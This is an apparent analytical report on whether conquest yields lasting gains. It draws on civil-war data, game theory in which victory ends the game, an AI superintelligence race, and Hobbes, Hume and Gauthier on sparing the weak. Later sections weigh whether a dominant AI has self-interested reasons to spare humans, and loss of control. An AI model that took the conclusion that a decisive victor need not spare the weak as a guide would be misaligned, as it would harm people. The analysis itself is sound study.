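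Some imposed settlements last longer than others. Peterson and Quackenbush noted in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal* (2010) that earlier research had done little to explain why.

The severity of a defeat also matters. *Understanding the impact of extreme war outcomes on future fights* (2026) compares states that suffered limited defeats with states that lost their government or their independence. The second group was less likely to use force afterwards. When these states fought again, they tended to fight someone other than the victor. The article's explanation is that a crushing defeat weakens a state only temporarily but reduces its hostility to the victor for longer. If that is right, even a loser that recovers fully may leave the winner's gains alone.

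But conquest does not always stop the fighting. *Victory without peace* studies cases in which the defeat of a regular army led to guerrilla war. Iraq is a well-known example. The American-led invasion of 2003 defeated its army within weeks, but years of insurgency followed.

Civil wars allow a more direct comparison between victory and agreement. They are also harder to end. According to *Civil War Termination* (2013), the median civil war after 1945 lasted about seven years, compared with less than three months for wars between states. The political scientist Harrison Wagner argued that victory should be more stable than a negotiated settlement, because the parties to a settlement keep the means to fight again, while victory destroys the loser's organisation.

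Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, tested this on 91 civil wars. Victories were more stable than negotiated settlements only in wars over identity, such as those between ethnic or religious groups, where they were also more likely to lead to genocide. Some victories may have lasted because the winner killed the people who could have challenged it.

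Toft's *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) used a larger set of wars, each averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Her counts for wars from 1940 to 2000 were as follows.

| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that recurred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Of all victories, 12% broke down, about half the rate for settlements. The numbers are small, though. If one of the five failed settlements had held, settlements would have failed at the same rate as government victories. Toft also ran a regression that controlled for the number of deaths, the intensity of the fighting, and whether the war was about identity or territory. Victory reduced the chance of recurrence by 24 percentage points compared with all other endings, and a negotiated settlement raised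 it by 27. When she added income per person, the effect of settlements was no longer statistically significant, but income data were missing for more than half of her cases.

Toft argued that a lasting peace needs both the benefits of cooperation and a threat of punishment for breaking the agreement, which is close to what the theory of repeated games would suggest. She also argued that negotiators since the end of the Cold War had relied too heavily on the benefits, but she did not conclude that outsiders should let civil wars run their course.

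Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, reached a similar conclusion about enforcement. Between 1940 and 1990, only 20% of civil wars ended in negotiated settlements, compared with 55% of wars between states. Talks to end a civil war always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. This counts against the argument from repetition, which is meant for agents with nobody to enforce their agreements. The terms and the mediator may also matter. The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* links leadership by the United Nations, together with provisions for including women after the war, to a 37% lower probability of recurrence.

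### Selection effects and the meaning of "lasting"

These comparisons do not show that winning makes peace last, because wars that end in victory differ from the start. A side that wins outright is often much stronger than its opponent, and the peace may last because of that difference in strength. It might have lasted just as long under an agreement. In Toft's data, wars that ended in victory had lasted about five and a half years on average, while those that ended in settlement had lasted more than 14, so negotiators may have been dealing with harder cases.

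An opposite bias favors settlements, because two thirds of them came in the 1990s and had less time to fail before Toft's data ended than victories from the 1940s or 1950s. She checked her results with a model of the risk in each year of peace and found the same pattern. Settlements raised the yearly risk of a new war by almost 400%, and victories lowered it by roughly 75%.

The data also leave out some of the most one-sided victories. To exclude massacres and genocides, Toft reasonably counted a conflict as a civil war only if the stronger side suffered at least 5% of the deaths. A group that was nearly wiped out is the least likely to take back what it lost, so the excluded cases probably include some very durable gains.

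Researchers also use "lasting" in different ways. Toft counted a war as over after five years without violence, which usually leaves time for at least one election. The phoenix factor works over a generation, and premise 2 covers all future time. The peace researcher Peter Wallensteen instead requires respect for human dignity, physical security and a predictable future. The Kroc Institute's *New Book Examines Conditions for Lasting Peace* reports his finding that settlements since the Cold War were more likely than victories to produce such peace. Toft and Wallensteen could both be right, since a brutal government may keep order for decades without meeting Wallensteen's standard.

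In Toft's data, ten of 81 victories led to another war, but the earlier winner may have won that war too. For premise 2, the recurrence rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the same opponent took the gains back during the years she studied.

### Territory and states that did not come back

A more direct test is whether conquerors still hold what they took. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By this definition, about a third of the states that existed at some point between 1816 and 2000 died, most of them violently. States caught between two rivals were especially at risk. Violent deaths became very rare after 1945, which Fazal attributes to a norm against conquest that the United States did much to enforce.

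Some states that lost their independence later regained it, as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did in 1991, 51 years after the Soviet Union annexed them. Others never did, including the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, which became part of Italy in 1861, and Hanover.

The decline of conquest since 1945 has mainly been a decline in the conquest of whole countries. Dan Altman, in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020), found that attempts to seize parts of countries remained far more common than earlier studies had suggested. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and tried to avoid a war over it.

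Only some of these seizures lasted. India still holds Goa, which it took from Portugal in 1961, and China still holds the western Paracel Islands, which it took from South Vietnam in 1974. Argentina held the Falkland Islands for 74 days in 1982 before Britain retook them. Iraq held Kuwait for about seven months before a US-led coalition drove it out.

History News Network's *Trump says that spoils belong to the victor* contrasts today's consensus against conquest with the 19th century, when victors expected to keep their spoils and rarely faced a coordinated response. If winners now find it harder to keep what they take, it is often because third parties respond. Such responses depend on there being many strong states, so an agent with no rivals of similar strength would have less to fear from them.

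### Carthage and Germany

Three well-known defeats show how much depends on what happens to the loser.

Rome and Carthage fought three wars. After the second, which ended in 201 BC, Rome took Carthage's possessions in Spain and nearly all of its warships, and made it pay an indemnity over fifty years. Carthage recovered so well that within about ten years it offered to pay the rest at once. Rome attacked again in 149 BC, partly because some Romans feared this recovery. In 146 BC it destroyed the city, sold the survivors into slavery and took the territory. Rome held the territory for nearly six centuries, until the Vandals captured it in AD 439.

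Rome did lose its gains eventually, as premise 2 says, but such a distant loss would hardly affect a decision. If an agent gives each year 0.99 times the weight of the year before, a loss 584 years away counts about 0.3% as much as the same loss today. The Vandals also had no connection with Carthage, so sparing it would not have protected Rome from them.

Germany after 1919 fits premise 2 much better. The Treaty of Versailles took about an eighth of its territory in Europe, limited its army to 100,000 men and required reparations. But Germany remained a single state with most of its industry, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in 1930. Germany rearmed, and in June 1940, 21 years after the treaty, it defeated France and took back Alsace-Lorraine. Historians disagree about whether the treaty was too harsh or too weakly enforced. Even here, France regained Alsace-Lorraine within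 a few years, because Germany's other enemies defeated Germany.

In 1945 the Allies occupied and divided all of Germany, and the country lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory. Millions of Germans fled or were driven from the lost areas. West Germany's economy recovered within the time expected from the phoenix factor, and it joined NATO in 1955. But it never tried to retake the lost land by force, and reunited Germany confirmed the border with Poland by treaty in 1990. Poland and Russia have held their shares of the land for more than 80 years.

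The Soviet Union kept some of its gains from the Second World War and lost others. The Soviet authorities expelled the German population of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad, and Russia still has the city. Moscow lost control of East Germany, where the Germans had stayed.

After 1919, Germany kept the means to recover and a strong wish to reverse the result. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, leaving it no means to recover. West Germany regained much of its strength after 1945, but it depended on the United States for protection and traded freely with its neighbours, and another war could have turned nuclear. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, but they do show that a winner can sometimes secure its gains by destroying the loser and sometimes by making it an ally, although only the second method supports the argument for cooperation.

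### The risk of losing by cooperating

Cooperation is not necessarily safer than fighting, even if every fighter loses eventually. A cooperating agent can lose too, because its partner may betray it or a third party may attack. If the risk of this is 0.03 in every round, a cooperator is also certain to lose eventually. Premise 2 therefore gives no reason to cooperate unless cooperation carries a lower risk than fighting.

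Suppose A can fight one war now, with a 0.1 risk of losing, and then face a risk of only 0.01 in each later round because its rival is weaker. It can instead cooperate in every round, with a 0.03 risk of losing each time. Cooperation is safer for the first four rounds, but from the fifth round on, A is more likely to have avoided a loss if it fought. After 20 rounds, it has a 0.74 chance of never having lost if it fought and 0.54 if it cooperated.

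We can use Toft's figures to roughly compare fighting and settling in a single conflict, if we ignore the selection effects and treat her recurrence rates as the effects of victory and settlement. Suppose A has a 0.05 chance of losing a war today. If it fights and wins, there is a 0.12 chance of another war, in which A's risk is again 0.05. Its total risk of losing is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.12 × 0.05, or about 0.056. If A settles instead, there is a 0.22 chance of another war. If the balance of power stays the same, A's total risk is 0.22 × 0.05, or 0.011, so settling is much safer even though war recurs more often after settlements.

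Settling can become riskier for A than fighting now if the rival uses the peace to catch up. If a later war would be an even contest, A's total risk from settling rises to 0.11, about twice the risk from fighting now. The two options carry equal risk when A's chance of losing the later war is about 0.25. Settlement is safer for A only if something keeps its rival from growing that strong, or makes a later war less likely than Toft's figures suggest. Inspected limits on weapons or a third-party guarantee could do this, but repeated conflict does not by itself provide either.

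## When one victory can end the game

Grim trigger works only if the injured player survives to carry out its threat. Axelrod set this problem aside by assuming that neither player can eliminate the other. But some victories remove the loser for good, as Rome's victory over Carthage did in 146 BC. Game theorists call the result an absorbing state, which players can enter but never leave. When a war can end in one, patience may give a player a reason to fight, because a patient player puts more weight on the lasting gains from victory.

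### Patience as a reason to attack

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 equally in every round. A can leave things as they are or attack. An attack reduces A's payoff by 0.5, in this round only. It gives A a 0.6 chance of taking the whole prize in this round and every later one, and a 0.4 chance of getting none of it ever again. The example and its numbers are this report's own.

Peace is worth 0.5 / (1 − δ) to A, and war is worth 0.6 / (1 − δ) − 0.5.

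| δ | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 59.5 |

A does better by attacking when δ is above 0.8. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a patient player cooperates because a defector gains once and loses in every later round. Here patience leads A to fight, because A suffers the war's losses only once and gains an average of 0.1 in every round.

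War is less attractive if the winner may lose its gains, as premise 2 claims it will. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a victorious A has a 10% chance after each round of losing everything for good. War is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) − 0.5, or about 2.7, compared with 5 for peace. The two are equal when the chance of loss is about 1% a round, so A should attack only if it expects to hold its gains for more than about a hundred rounds.

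But the winner may not lose everything. If the end of either side's dominance only restores the equal division, then at a 10% rate, war is worth 5.03 to A, slightly more than peace, and the break-even rate rises to 11%. Premise 2 is therefore a much stronger argument for peace if the winner eventually loses everything than if the two sides return to an equal division.

The example also assumes that the division is fixed. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning because it is stronger, B can keep the peace at δ = 0.9 by raising A's share to 0.55, which is within the bargaining range. If the advantage belongs to whoever strikes first, this doesn't work, because each side needs at least 0.55 of the prize to refrain from attacking, and those shares add up to 1.1. Fearon counts such first-strike advantages as a commitment problem because both sides would gain if they could credibly promise not to attack,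 but neither can.

Finally, the example assumes that peace lasts. Suppose δ is 0.7 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.5. Lasting peace is then worth 1.67 to A, and attacking is worth 1.5. But if B strikes first, A has only a 0.4 chance of winning. A does better to attack now if it thinks the chance of B striking first is more than about 11% in each later round.

### The cost of an armed peace

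Economists have developed several models in which a longer future makes conflict worse. In Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, two sides waste more on conflict when they value the future more, when their resources are larger or could grow faster, and when fighting is more effective. The sides could not settle in this model. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that war can occur even when the sides can settle. An advantage won today makes it easier to win another tomorrow, so a side that settles gives up the chance of a permanent lead.

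*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives a simple version of the argument. In each round, two sides compete for a prize and pay for arms because neither can trust an agreement to disarm. They then either fight or settle, with one side paying the other as much as a settlement requires. War destroys part of that round's prize, but the winner takes the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

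War destroys an amount D once, while peace obliges the two sides to spend a total of E on arms in each later round. The discounted cost of those later arms is δE / (1 − δ). The two sides fight when this exceeds D, that is, when

δ > D / (D + E).

If war destroys 30 and the sides together spend 60 a round on arms, they fight when δ is above one third. The side more likely to win gets a larger share of any settlement, but the odds of winning do not affect whether the two settle.

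The threshold can change when the sides choose how much to spend on arms. A more patient side values victory more and so buys more arms, which makes peace more expensive. If war destroys half of one round's prize and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total arms spending, the model predicts peace only when δ is below about 0.44.

Permanent disarmament would remove this reason for war. An earlier version of the paper, McBride and Skaperdas's *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009), explains why the usual threats may not sustain disarmament. A side that secretly rearms and wins has nothing to fear from a loser that can no longer fight. Even where threats could sustain disarmament, war would probably also be an equilibrium for some values of δ, so greater patience would not clearly favour peace.

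McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, use a related model with an endless future. They later showed that the main results still hold when a side has to lose a series of small conflicts before it drops out. The 2009 version applies the reasoning to lawsuits. A company that expects many similar claims may refuse a cheap settlement and go to court, because a favourable ruling would discourage later claimants.

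McBride and Skaperdas also use the model to interpret the First World War. Once trench warfare had made the costs clear and a quick victory unlikely, misjudgment of the enemy's strength alone could not explain why either side kept fighting. They suggest that each government fought on for the chance to dominate long after the war. This would fit the local truces, since a private soldier had little to gain from his country's dominance and much to lose from a raid. But the war had many other causes, and the model does not show how much this one mattered.

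### A laboratory test

McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction on 72 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair competed for a prize of 100 points a round. Both players paid 30 points for arms and then chose between "split", which meant peace with equal shares, and "flip", which meant war. If either chose war, the computer picked a winner at random and war destroyed 30 points of that round's prize. The winner then received 100 points in every later round and the loser received nothing.

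The chance of another round took one of three values. The table gives the average total each player could expect from peace and from war, and what participants did.

| Chance of another round | Points from peace | Points from war | Participants who chose war | Pairs who stayed at peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

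The share choosing war more than doubled between the first and second rows. The further rise from 63% to 66% was not statistically significant, even though war had become much more profitable. This may be because some people disliked the risk of ending up with nothing. Of the 72 participants, 39 chose war more often at both of the higher probabilities than they did when there was only one round. Participants who could explain afterwards why a longer game favoured war were much more likely to follow this pattern.

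In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in a 2005 prisoner's dilemma experiment and found that a longer expected future led to more cooperation. The two experiments suggest that how people respond to a longer expected future depends on whether a betrayed player can still retaliate.

However, the participants' choice was easier than a real decision about war. Both players had the same chance of winning, so whenever war had the higher expected payoff for one, it did for the other too. Each player chose only once, and a pair that chose peace stayed at peace for the rest of the game. Participants therefore had no opportunity to build trust, make threats or negotiate a different division. The experiment shows that people will take a costly gamble when its prize lasts longer, but it does not show that they would fail to settle if they could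 bargain.

Other evidence shows how much it matters what happens to the loser. In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014) studied groups whose members could produce wealth or fight over it. Fighting fell considerably when the same people met repeatedly, because some groups stopped altogether, often after heavy fighting at first. To reach peace, players had to make themselves vulnerable and give up the chance to take a defeated opponent's resources. A spared opponent could respond in later rounds, unlike the losers in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment.

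### Why the folk theorem does not carry over

The standard folk theorem assumes that players face the same stage game in every round. A war that eliminates a player breaks this assumption. Game theorists model such situations with stochastic games, in which today's actions can change the game that players face tomorrow. Prajit Dutta proved a folk theorem for stochastic games in 1995, and in 2011 Johannes Hörner and colleagues extended this kind of result to players who see only noisy signals of each other's actions.

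Both results require, roughly, that the starting state stops mattering in the long run. For very patient players, the possible average payoffs and each player's minmax payoff must be the same from every state. Two fishing fleets that share a lake can meet this condition if the fish always recover from overfishing, but not if the fleets can fish the stock to extinction.

Permanent victory violates the condition in the same way. Before a war, A and B can divide the prize in any proportion, so many pairs of averages are possible. After A has won, the only possible averages are 1 for A and 0 for B, however patient they are. The theorem therefore does not apply to a game in which one side can win for good.

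Peace may still be an equilibrium in such a game. In the first example, peace is better for A than war at any δ below 0.8. It would be better at every δ if war permanently destroyed a fifth of the prize, because A would then expect only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a round from fighting. Patience makes war more attractive only when the gains outlast the damage, which they would not if a nuclear war ruined the disputed territory.

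### When power is about to shift

The commitment problem can also lead to war when one side expects to become weaker, as Fearon and Powell both argue.

Suppose A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 now but 0.1 from the next round on. The prize is worth 1 per round, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and the winner keeps the whole prize forever. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.5.

1. If A fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5.
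2. If A waits a round, war will be worth only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 to it. B will then have no reason to give A more than 0.5 in total.
3. The most B can offer A now is the whole prize for this round, followed by that weak position. This is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45.

A therefore attacks, even though an equal division forever would be worth 5 to each side and war is worth 4.5. B would promise that division today, but A knows that B could demand nearly everything in the next round.

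Greater patience makes war more likely here too. When δ is below about 0.67, B can satisfy A by handing over this round's prize. Above that level, the prize is not enough, because A has too much to lose in later rounds. McBride and Skaperdas note that laboratory participants also fought more in this kind of situation when the future mattered more.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in seven equal steps, B could avoid war by giving A about 0.96 of the prize in the first round and a little less each round after that. A large loan would also help, since B could pay A about 4.05 at once and still do better than by fighting. But B would need a lender who trusted it to repay, and few could force a dominant power to repay.

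### States racing for superintelligence

Writers on AI have applied similar reasoning to countries competing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give countries that have it complete dominance over those that don't. If so, the first country to build it could reach an absorbing state in which no rival can retaliate. Supporters of a race conclude that the United States must win it and that relying on cooperation with China would be naive.

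Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this premise for the sake of argument and conclude that racing is self-defeating. They also assume that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival. Under these assumptions, they identify three dangers.

- A rival that expects to lose may attack first, for instance by bombing data centres or chip factories.
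- A system powerful enough to defeat the world's armies would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Progress fast enough to give one state a decisive lead would also leave little time to develop controls.
- Whoever controlled the system would gain power over their own country too, which could end democracy there.

The first danger is the commitment problem again. Like A in the example above, a state that is falling behind has a fair chance of winning a war today and almost none later. Spying reduces this danger, because a rival that can steal the leader's research has less reason to attack, but it creates another problem by leaving the leader with little to gain from being ahead.

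The third danger is a weaker argument for mutual restraint because it gives a democracy a reason to hold back, but a government that already concentrates power may not see the outcome as a loss.

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state should race no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma instead, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should hold back if it expects the other to do so.

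The right description depends on the risk of losing control and on how much a state values victory. Suppose both states value victory at 1, defeat at −1, loss of control at −4, and a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 0. The first system decides the outcome, and if both states race, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives A's expected payoffs.

| Risk of losing control | A's choice | B holds back | B builds |
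|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 0 | −1.3 |
| 10% | Build | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 30% | Hold back | 0 | −1.9 |
| 30% | Build | −0.5 | −1.2 |

If the risk of losing control is 10%, A does better by building no matter what B does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 30%, A's best reply is to copy B, so the game is a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other at a risk of 20%. More generally, if loss of control is k times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 1 / (1 + k).

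Katzke and Futerman suggest that any non-negligible risk is enough to make both states prefer restraint. That follows if states care only about security, because victory is then worth nothing in itself and the threshold falls to zero, but not if a state also wants to dominate. Restraint also requires both governments to take the danger seriously. If A puts the risk at 30% and B puts it at 10%, B will build, and A's best reply is to build too.

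Even a trust dilemma can end in a race. With the 30% risk in the table, A should hold back only if it is at least 58% confident that B will too. A cautious state that thought B equally likely to build or hold back would therefore build. Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, A needs only 11% confidence, but they chose those numbers to illustrate the game's structure and did not estimate them.

Another of their examples shows how a state might risk human survival. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it builds superintelligence. It would hold back if it could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%.

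A race could also make the technology itself more dangerous, as Katzke and Futerman argue, because states would shift effort from safety to speed. Suppose the risk in the table were 30% with one builder but more than about 48% with two. A would then do better to hold back even if B built, because the added danger would outweigh the chance of winning.

Katzke and Futerman propose that states verify each other's restraint. They argue that a project of this size would be hard to hide because it would need so much energy, equipment and staff, and that inspectors could distinguish it from civilian AI. Inspectors can count data centres, but the second claim is harder to accept because the same chips can run a customer service program or train a dangerous system.

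### Substitutes for repetition

If a loser cannot punish the winner, a third party might. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that courts and other third parties may be needed where trust is too hard to establish. In the first example, suppose a third party has a 20% chance in each round of restoring the equal division after a war. A then gains nothing by attacking, however patient it is, because its expected gain of 0.1 a round no longer lasts long enough to make up for what it loses by fighting. A longer future can also help, since it gives both sides more reason to invest in such institutions. But the third party must be able to overpower the winner. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait could do this, but there may be no coalition that could overpower a state with a decisive advantage.

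Parties can also divide one large act of trust into smaller ones. Suppose A and B each plan to destroy their missiles. Each gains 10 from the other's disarmament and loses 6 from its own, so each gains 4 if both disarm. If they do it all at once, each is better off cheating. They can instead disarm in stages and stop as soon as either cheats. A side that cheats avoids losing 6 times the fraction due at that stage, but forgoes a gain of 4 times the fraction left for later stages. If the stages follow each other quickly, neither side gains by cheating as long as each stage covers at most 40% of the remaining missiles. After five stages of 40%, both have destroyed 92% of their missiles.

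This plan must not have a known last stage, because of backward induction. No stage can give one side the means to win outright. In the first example, where δ is 0.9, an attacker's chance of victory must never exceed 0.55. A single 40% reduction might be too large to guarantee this, so the sides might have to move more slowly.

A more radical solution is for agents to inspect each other's decision procedures. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes earlier research in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing a move. If both programs cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round. This does not depend on later punishment, so it could work where one betrayal ends the game.

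Agents may not need to see each other's whole program to cooperate. In one of the paper's examples, mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma gives 3 points, mutual defection gives 1, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, then sees the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if this total is no higher than its own threshold. If both choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get 3 points each. If one lowers its threshold to 0.8, it defects 40% of the time, but the total also rises, so the other player defects 20% of the time. The player who lowered its threshold then averages only 2.8 points, so it has no reason to make the change.

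Learning systems do not easily find such equilibria. When the researchers trained randomly initialised policies to respond to each other, the policies generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after being trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies. Full inspection is even harder, because a neural network would have to take another network at least as large as itself as input. Full inspection also permits many equilibria, including some that are worse for the players than those of the original game.

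Inspection would also have to be trustworthy, because B learns nothing useful from reading a harmless program if A can then run a different one. B needs to know that the program it has seen controls A's weapons and that A cannot replace it before acting. States can inspect each other's missiles and data centres, but they have no comparable way to inspect how another government will decide to use them.

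## Whether fear of stronger agents gives a reason to spare weaker ones

A party too weak to retaliate may still be safe if its opponent fears someone stronger. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether self-interest gives the strong any reason to respect people who cannot hurt them. Some people interested in advanced AI have recently argued that a strong agent has reason to spare the weak in case it meets someone stronger.

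### Hobbes and the Foole

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), began from the claim that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but nobody is strong enough to be safe alone, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger.

Hobbes then answered an imaginary opponent he called the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking them is called unjust, but asks why it should be against reason to break one when doing so benefits the breaker. His best case is a betrayal, such as seizing a kingdom, that gains the betrayer so much that he no longer has to care about other people's power, which is the absorbing state described in the previous section.

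Hobbes replied that an action likely to end in ruin is unreasonable even if luck happens to save the person who takes it. Betrayal is likely to end in ruin because nobody can survive without allies where there is no government, and allies will not knowingly accept someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. A betrayer can join or stay in an alliance only if its members are mistaken about him, and he cannot count on that. Hobbes also thought that a rebel could not reasonably expect to win a kingdom, and that one who did would teach others to rebel against him.

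This reply works only if the betrayal is likely to be discovered and the betrayer still needs allies afterwards. The Foole reasons from the same self-interest that Hobbes does, and *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* calls the line between their views very fine. Hobbes seems to have accepted that the reply fails for someone who needs no allies. In chapter 31 he wrote that if any man had had irresistible power, there would have been no reason for him not to rule everyone as he saw fit, though he thought only God had such power.

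Fear of others does not always lead to restraint, either. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that the most reasonable way to be secure is to master as many people as possible, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. An agent that fears meeting a stronger one could follow this advice by taking over its weaker neighbours first.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice* (1751), David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make us feel its resentment. Hume thought that compassion would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not bind us, and they would own things only as long as we let them. Annette Baier explains in *Hume on Resentment* that Hume limits true society to rough equals, whose interests help determine the conventions from which duties of justice arise.

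Hume thought that humans stood in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans' great superiority had tempted them to see Native Americans in the same way, and to abandon justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He treated women as a different case because, although men acting together had the physical force to keep them in subjection, women could usually break up the men's alliance. A weaker group may therefore gain protection by dividing the stronger one, without becoming stronger itself.

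The philosopher David Gauthier developed Hobbes's approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He described morality as the constraints that rational, self-interested people would accept in a bargain that benefits them all. His answer to the Foole was that people who keep fair agreements with others like themselves do better than people who cheat whenever it benefits them, as long as they can tell the two types apart well enough.

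We can use Axelrod's payoffs to work out how well people must recognise trustworthiness for the trustworthy to do better than cheats. Suppose half of a population are cheats, who always defect. The other half are trustworthy, and cooperate only with people they believe are trustworthy too. If two trustworthy people recognise each other with probability a, and a cheat fools a trustworthy person with probability e, the trustworthy do better on average when a is more than 2.5 times e. For example, if cheats fool trustworthy people 30% of the time, the trustworthy do better if they recognise each other 80% of the time, but not if they do so only 70% of the time.

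Only those who can offer something take part in such a bargain. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside this kind of morality. Many philosophers, including Martha Nussbaum in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), see this as a reason to reject the theory.

Gauthier gave the weak some protection by ruling out gains from coercion before bargaining starts. Nobody may improve their own position by making another person worse off than that person would have been in their absence. He illustrated the reason with a story about masters who agree to stop using force if their slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Once the threat is gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep to those terms. But this matters only to masters who want willing service. Gauthier himself said that the rule would have no rationale without the prospect of cooperation, so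 an agent that needs nothing from the weak has no such reason to follow it.

### The insurance argument

The online forum post closest to premise 2 gives a five-step argument for sparing even those who have nothing to offer.

1. In an open world, no agent can be sure that it will never meet a stronger one.
2. The stronger agent is in the same position, because it may meet one that is stronger still.
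3. They would all gain from a rule that the strong treat well anyone who has treated the weak well.
4. Each agent can work out this rule for itself and can recognise others who follow it.
5. A rational agent therefore spares the weak, and the cost of doing so is like an insurance premium.

The author compares following the rule to joining an alliance. Since agents of any strength and with any goals can join, this alliance has more potential members than any other. The author also considers whether very capable AI systems might adopt the rule only among themselves and leave humans out, and replies that nothing would stop even more capable systems from drawing the line higher and excluding those systems in turn. This is a good reply if every possible line is arbitrary. But Hume's line, between those who can make their resentment felt and those who cannot, is not arbitrary for a self-interested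 agent, because it marks where the danger of retaliation ends.

The first step is plausible, although an earlier section showed that an agent's risk of defeat can fall fast enough for it never to lose. The author argues that because the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, an AI system built on Earth would probably not be the first of its kind. But astronomers have found no sign of other intelligent life. The author concedes that if such life is rare enough or too far away to reach, a strong agent could ignore the argument.

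A commenter made this objection with a fable about lions and gazelles. A lion that spares gazelles for fear of dragons goes hungry, while lions that don't believe in dragons eat well and have more cubs. The author replied that an AI system planning for billions of years could not rule out dragons, that meeting one would be fatal, and that leaving humans a small protected area would take very few of its resources. This answers a rational agent's doubts about being cautious, but not the point about reproduction. If agents that ignore the danger grow faster, they may outnumber the cautious ones before any stronger agent appears.

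Another commenter imagined two civilisations starting from the same point, one of which gives up resources to accommodate weaker neighbours while the other takes whatever it can, and could not say which would win when they met. The author agreed that this was unclear and suggested that members of the alliance should concentrate on growth at first, keeping the weak safe in small areas. That would reduce what members give up, but also what the weak receive.

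Others asked what would enforce an agreement between agents of very unequal power, and whether humans trade with mosquitoes or buffalo. The author replied that the alliance would give more power to members who helped others. It would also need very good ways to investigate its members, because agents have reason to lie about their strength and their past.

The hardest objection is that an agent that knows it is the strongest has nobody to fear. Suppose ten agents have known ranks, with agent 10 at the top. Agent 10 exploits anyone it likes, whatever their record. Agent 9 fears only agent 10, whose treatment of it does not depend on its record, so agent 9 has no reason to spare agent 8. Agent 8 can work this out too, and the same backward induction used earlier for rounds of play continues down the ranks until no agent has a reason to spare a weaker one.

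The author answered that no agent could know it was the strongest without first finding out why the universe looks empty. That stops the unravelling only if agents stay uncertain enough. In a similar argument on another forum, a civilisation gets a payoff of 3 for exploiting a weaker one and 2 for sparing it. It later gets 2 if a stronger civilisation spares it and 0 if one exploits it. Sparing the weaker civilisation means giving up 1 now for a possible gain of 2 later, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting a stronger civilisation that follows the rule is above one half. An agent that has explored a large region and found nobody might reasonably put the chance much lower.

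### Learning the record and reasoning alike

The fourth step of the insurance argument can work in two ways. In a causal version, stronger agents find out how an agent has treated the weak and respond accordingly. In the other version, an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents, possibly including stronger ones, will choose, even if nobody finds out about it.

The second idea is clearest for exact copies. If two copies of the same program play a single prisoner's dilemma with the same information, they will make the same choice, so a copy that cooperates can expect 3 points and one that defects can expect 1. Causal decision theorists don't think this is a reason to cooperate, because neither choice affects the other, but evidential decision theorists do, because they think an agent should prefer the choice that is evidence of the best outcome.

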